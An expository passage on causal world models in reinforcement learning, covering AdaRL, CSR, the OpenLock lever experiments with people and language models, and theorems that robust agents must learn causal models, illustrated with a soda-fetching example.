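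Records of many buildings may not be enough to learn the equation for $F$. Suppose the caretaker puts a pot in the exit whenever the door is one-way, and never otherwise. Then every free path in the records has a two-way door and no pot, and every blocked path has a one-way door and a pot. The equations $F := T$ and $F := 1-P$ both fit these records as well as the true one. Observation alone cannot rule out either equation, but removing the pot beside a one-way door would rule out $F := T$, and adding a pot beside a two-way door would rule out $F := 1-P$. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the state of a door determines both the reward and a light. An agent that learns only associations is likely to conclude that the light also affects the reward.

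### Estimating what changed

Often nobody tells the agent what is different about the target. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, present a method that learns which parts of an environment vary and re-estimates only those. In environment $k$, each state variable follows the equation

$$s_{i,t} = f_i\big(c_i^{s}\odot s_{t-1},\;\; c_i^{a}\,a_{t-1},\;\; c_i^{\theta}\odot\theta_k,\;\; \epsilon_{i,t}\big)$$

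The masks $c$ consist of zeros and ones, and multiplying by them removes every variable that does not influence $s_i$. Together, the masks form a causal graph. The vector $\theta_k$ holds a few *change factors*, such as gravity, that stay constant within an environment but differ between environments. All environments share the functions and the masks.

AdaRL collects data in several source environments with a random policy and fits this model with a neural network. It then uses the graph to find the relevant variables, which are those that affect the next reward directly or affect another relevant variable. It trains a single policy that takes the relevant state variables and change factors as inputs. In the target environment, it estimates $\theta$ from a small sample and runs the policy without further training.

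Huang and colleagues tested AdaRL on Cartpole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The table shows average scores for agents that observe the full state, over 30 runs with a target sample of 50.

| What changed | Agent trained fully in the target | One policy for all sources | AdaRL without masks | AdaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity, within the source range | 2,486 | 1,099 | 1,941 | 2,218 |
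| Gravity, outside it | 694 | 205 | 440 | 508 |
| Cart mass, within the source range | 2,678 | 749 | 1,946 | 2,260 |
| Cart mass, outside it | 1,406 | 371 | 875 | 1,002 |
| Both, within the source range | 1,984 | 365 | 1,157 | 1,428 |
| Both, outside it | 939 | 337 | 596 | 689 |

Roughly three quarters of AdaRL's advantage over the single policy comes from estimating the change factors, and the explicit graph adds the rest. The scores vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 982 in the first row. The graph helped more when the agent saw camera images and only the noise in them changed. Inside the source range, AdaRL then scored 7,817 with masks and 5,541 without them. Outside it, the scores were 3,641 with masks and 2,019 without. The masks let the policy ignore the noise, which has no effect on the best action.

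For the soda route, a change factor could record whether the door opens both ways. This would work only if the source buildings included both kinds of door, because a change factor can switch off a known influence but cannot add one that was absent from every source. The small target sample would also have to include an attempt to go back through the door, and in the original building that attempt leaves the agent trapped for the rest of the episode.

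### Adding variables that the source did not have

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, extend this approach to targets with new variables. Their method, CSR, adapts in three steps:

1. It re-estimates the change factors and leaves the rest of the model alone. If the model now predicts the next observation about as well as it did in the source, CSR reuses the policy.
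2. Otherwise, it adds variables to the graph, trains the new parts on a few samples and fine-tunes the policy. A search chooses how many variables to add.
3. It prunes variables that the estimated graph marks as irrelevant to the current task.

The Cartpole experiment puts agents through four tasks in a row, with images as input and a maximum score of 500.

| Method | Source task | New gravity and mass | Friction that varies along the track | Additional force levels |
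|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSR | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| AdaRL | 500 | 468 | 410 | 408 |
| Dreamer (a learned world model without a causal graph) | 500 | 398 | 312 | 356 |
| Deep Q-network | 103 | 66 | 107 | 104 |

CSR needed 50,000 steps for the source task, then 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 for the other three tasks. It had the highest average score in all five Atari games that Yang and colleagues tried. Without the masks, it learned more slowly in those games. Searching for the number of new variables takes a lot of computing time because each candidate number requires separate training.

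CSR's test for new variables could miss the changes that matter most to a task. If an agent uses a door once in a thousand steps, a wrong prediction about that door barely raises the average prediction error, even if the agent must go through it to reach the office. CSR also assumes that the causal graph stays fixed within a task. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) drops this assumption, and its agent learns several graphs and the hidden conditions that switch between them.

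An agent that is unsure what changed can take that uncertainty into account when it plans. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), the agent treats possible changes as interventions on a causal model and keeps a joint probability distribution over its state and the change. For example, if the agent believes with probability 0.8 that the soda has a free path to the office, fetching soda is worth 0.8 and fetching coffee 0.91, ignoring discounting, so it should fetch coffee. If it can first look at the exit without entering, it can fetch soda when the path is free and coffee otherwise, which is worth $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.91 \approx 0.98$, minus the penalty for the detour.

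### The same causal scheme with different levers

AdaRL and CSR carry over knowledge of particular variables. People can also carry over a more abstract pattern to objects they have never seen. Edmonds, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Theory-based Causal Transfer*, test this with OpenLock, a simulated escape room with seven levers and a locked door. Grey levers play a part in the lock and white ones never do, though the agent has to discover this. Each attempt allows three actions, and the agent has to find every sequence that opens the door. The lock follows one of two schemes:

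- Common cause: one lever frees several others, and any of these unlocks the door.
- Common effect: any of several levers frees one shared lever, which unlocks the door.

The agents first trained in rooms with three working levers, then moved to rooms with four, with either the same causal scheme or the other one. People got 30 attempts per room and saw each room once. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents learned nothing useful under these limits, so Edmonds and colleagues gave them 700 attempts per room and 200 passes through the rooms in each phase. Three of the six algorithms learned to solve four-lever rooms from scratch. But earlier training made every agent worse, except A2C in the common-cause rooms.

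The *theory-based learner* of Edmonds and colleagues did much better. It tracks which colours, positions and actions tend to produce a change, and it keeps a separate probability for each causal scheme. It combines the two to choose its next action, and discards hypotheses that fail. Given the same 30 attempts as people, it showed similar trends. For example, common-effect rooms with four levers were easier for it after training on the common-effect scheme than after training on the other scheme.

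This is evidence that a causal scheme helps an agent that has one, but the designers supplied the candidate schemes. The learner also lists every hypothesis in advance, which quickly becomes infeasible in larger problems. The reinforcement learning agents had a second disadvantage in the comparison. In the best reward setting, each solution earned a reward only the first time it was found, but the agents' 16-bit input recorded the levers and the door, not the solutions already found. This made their reward non-Markovian, so some of their difficulty may have come from a lack of memory, which a reward machine could have supplied.

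*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models from 2025 on OpenLock. With text input, all four found the solutions in fewer attempts on average than people did, though the difference was not significant for DeepSeek-V3.2. To test transfer, the researchers gave the models a description of the solutions from an earlier room with the same scheme.

| | Average attempts without earlier experience | With it | Reduction |
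|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | 33% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | 19% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | 18% (not significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 11% (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | −11% (not significant) |

People found even their first solution faster after training, while no model did. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the models lack human-like abstract causal schemes. That seems too strong, because the people had practised in earlier rooms, whereas the models only read a description of one. Practice could have taught people to ignore white levers. Doing so cuts the ordered pairs of levers from 42 to 12 and requires no knowledge of the scheme. Gemini needed an average of 1.1 attempts for its second solution, down from 3.3, so it clearly used the scheme once it knew which levers worked.

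*Structure mapping* handles an easier kind of change, in which only appearances differ. *Structure Mapping for Transferability of Causal Models* (Pruthi, González and colleagues, 2020) uses a grid world where the agent has to collect all keys before it opens a lock, and the target environment swaps the colours of keys and locks. When the old causal model mispredicts what an object does, the agent looks for an object in the source environment that behaves the same way and treats the two as the same kind. This could repair a labelling function after somebody repaints the coffee machine, but it would not help with a one-way door, because the method assumes that the causal rules are unchanged. The paper reports faster learning in the source environment, but the transfer tests were not yet finished.

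### A theorem about adaptable agents

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask whether an agent could adapt to many changes without any causal knowledge. They prove that it could not, under the following premises:

- The environment is a causal Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a probability distribution given its direct causes. The variables have finitely many values and include all common causes.
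- The agent makes one decision, and its reward is a known function of that decision and some of the variables. The decision does not influence any variable that affects the reward.
- At least one change to the environment's probabilities makes the old best policy suboptimal.
- The possible changes include every *local intervention*, which replaces a variable's value $v$ by $f(v)$ without regard to the other variables, and every random mixture of such interventions.
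- The agent receives a description of the change and responds without retraining. Under every change, its expected reward is at most $\delta$ below the best possible. This shortfall is its *regret*.

If $\delta$ is 0, the agent's choices determine the causal graph and all probabilities for the variables that affect the reward. For small $\delta$, they determine an approximate model that may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$. The theorem covers almost all environments of this kind, except finely tuned cases such as a variable that affects the spread of the reward but not its average.

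The soda route shows how the proof extracts this knowledge. Suppose the agent decides once between coffee, worth 0.91, and soda, worth 1 if the path is free and 0 if it is not. An observer wants to know $x$, the probability that the path is free when the door is one-way and the pot is in place. The observer tells the agent that with probability $q$ somebody has set up exactly this arrangement, and that otherwise the path is certainly free. Soda is then worth $1 - q(1-x)$, so an optimal agent switches from soda to coffee at

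$$q = \frac{0.09}{1-x}$$

If the agent switches at 0.09, $x$ must be 0. If it switched at 0.18, $x$ would be 0.5. Repeating the questions with the pot removed gives a different answer, which shows that the pot is a cause of the blocked path. But if the agent's regret can be as high as 0.01, a switch at 0.09 shows only that $x$ is at most about 0.11. If its regret is at most 0.001, that bound falls to about 0.01.

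Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to compute the best policy for any reward defined on its variables, under any change that replaces some of its probabilities. The model therefore remains useful when the task changes as well as the environment.

The theorem's premises are demanding. An agent that only has to cope with a missing pot needs to know only what the pot does. The theorem does not cover an agent that retrains in each new building. The second premise excludes most reinforcement learning, in which the agent's actions change the environment.

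### Extensions to agents that act

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove the second premise and apply the result to sequential tasks. Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), lists what their algorithm needs in advance: the names of all variables, the reward function, the variables immediately surrounding the decision, and the probabilities with which the decision affects its direct effects. In a new building, the agent may not know these direct effects, such as whether pushing the door opens it.

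Another theorem concerns agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent does well enough on goals with many steps, its policy determines the environment's transition probabilities. The proof uses bets. Imagine an agent that has to commit in advance to getting either at most $k$ good cups from 100 presses of the coffee button, or more than $k$. With a success rate of 0.9, an optimal agent bets on "more" up to $k = 89$ and on "at most" from $k = 90$, so its bets reveal a rate close to 0.9. If an agent falls short of the best success probability by a fraction of at most $\delta$ on goals with up to $n$ steps, the error in a transition probability $p$ is at most

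$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.9$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 0.045. Agents that only plan one step ahead need no such model. The proof assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other state, which the flower pot in the original grid prevents. The proof also concerns a fixed environment, so it does not imply that the agent knows what would happen if someone moved the pot.

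Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakens the requirements by requiring good performance only on average and allowing random policies. A related result shows that agents that cannot see the whole state must have the memory to distinguish situations that require different bets. Nayebi also proves that transition probabilities determine the effects of actions but in general not *counterfactuals*, which concern what would have happened otherwise. If two coffee machines each fail 10% of the time, we cannot tell from these probabilities whether a bad cup from one would have been a good cup from the other. That depends on whether the machines share a cause of failure, such as the water supply.

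Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. An agent trained where nobody ever moved a pot may therefore excel at its task without having learned anything about the effect of moving one.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

These theorems imply that one could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but they leave open whether the agent contains anything like a graph. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, therefore calls the term "world model" misleading, because it suggests a separate component that the agent consults. The post also objects that the agent in the theorem learns about interventions through a channel outside the modelled world, whereas a real agent has to notice a change, such as a missing pot, with its own sensors. Richens and Everitt's partial answer is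 that adapting to a change the agent has to detect is at least as hard as adapting to one it is told about, so it requires at least the same knowledge.

So the causal knowledge need not be symbolic or come from a person, but for transfer it matters whether a developer can inspect it. A developer can quickly delete the rule about soda from a causal diagram. To find the same belief in a neural network, the developer would have to query the network, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the extraction method of Richens and Everitt needs unlimited exact queries. The number of queries also grows quickly with the number of variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables, the algorithm of Ceriscioli and Mohan may have to try $2^{18}$, or 262,144, settings of the other variables to test whether one variable causes another, and each setting takes many queries.

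Experiments give mixed results on whether an explicit graph makes a learned model more accurate. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models with and without a causal graph on matched data. The graph made no difference to errors in new situations when the models observed the whole environment, but it helped when they observed only part of it or when the layout changed. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) adds a causal graph to several existing world models and reports that they generalise better with it.

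### The cost of writing, learning and checking

Causal knowledge takes little work to write down when a few known facts determine the outcome. The model of the soda route has one equation that matters. A similar model with ten yes-or-no features covers 1,024 possible buildings, and using it in a new building only requires checking ten facts, such as whether the pot is there. With temporal rules alone, somebody would have to work out the consequences again for every building. The hard part is choosing the variables. If a guard now stops anyone carrying soda and the model has no variable for guards, its prediction of a free path will be wrong even if somebody checks the pot correctly.

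Learning the causal structure takes data instead of human explanation. AdaRL used 10,000 trials of 40 steps in each Cartpole source, or 400,000 steps per source. This is practical in a simulator that can generate many environments, and each target then needs little further data. It makes little sense for a single office where a caretaker could explain the one-way door in a sentence.

As with causal diagrams, an agent that relies on a false prediction that a path is blocked may never try the path and discover the error. A developer with limited time should therefore first check the predictions that something is impossible, whether a person wrote them or a program learned them.

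The two sources of knowledge can be combined. The algorithm of Ceriscioli and Mohan can start from known causes and infer the others. Similarly, a developer could specify that doors and pots affect the path and leave the agent to estimate how often a particular door sticks. None of the experiments with AdaRL, CSR or OpenLock used a reward machine, so it is still unknown how learned change factors would compare with handwritten rules when a reward machine is transferred to a changed building.
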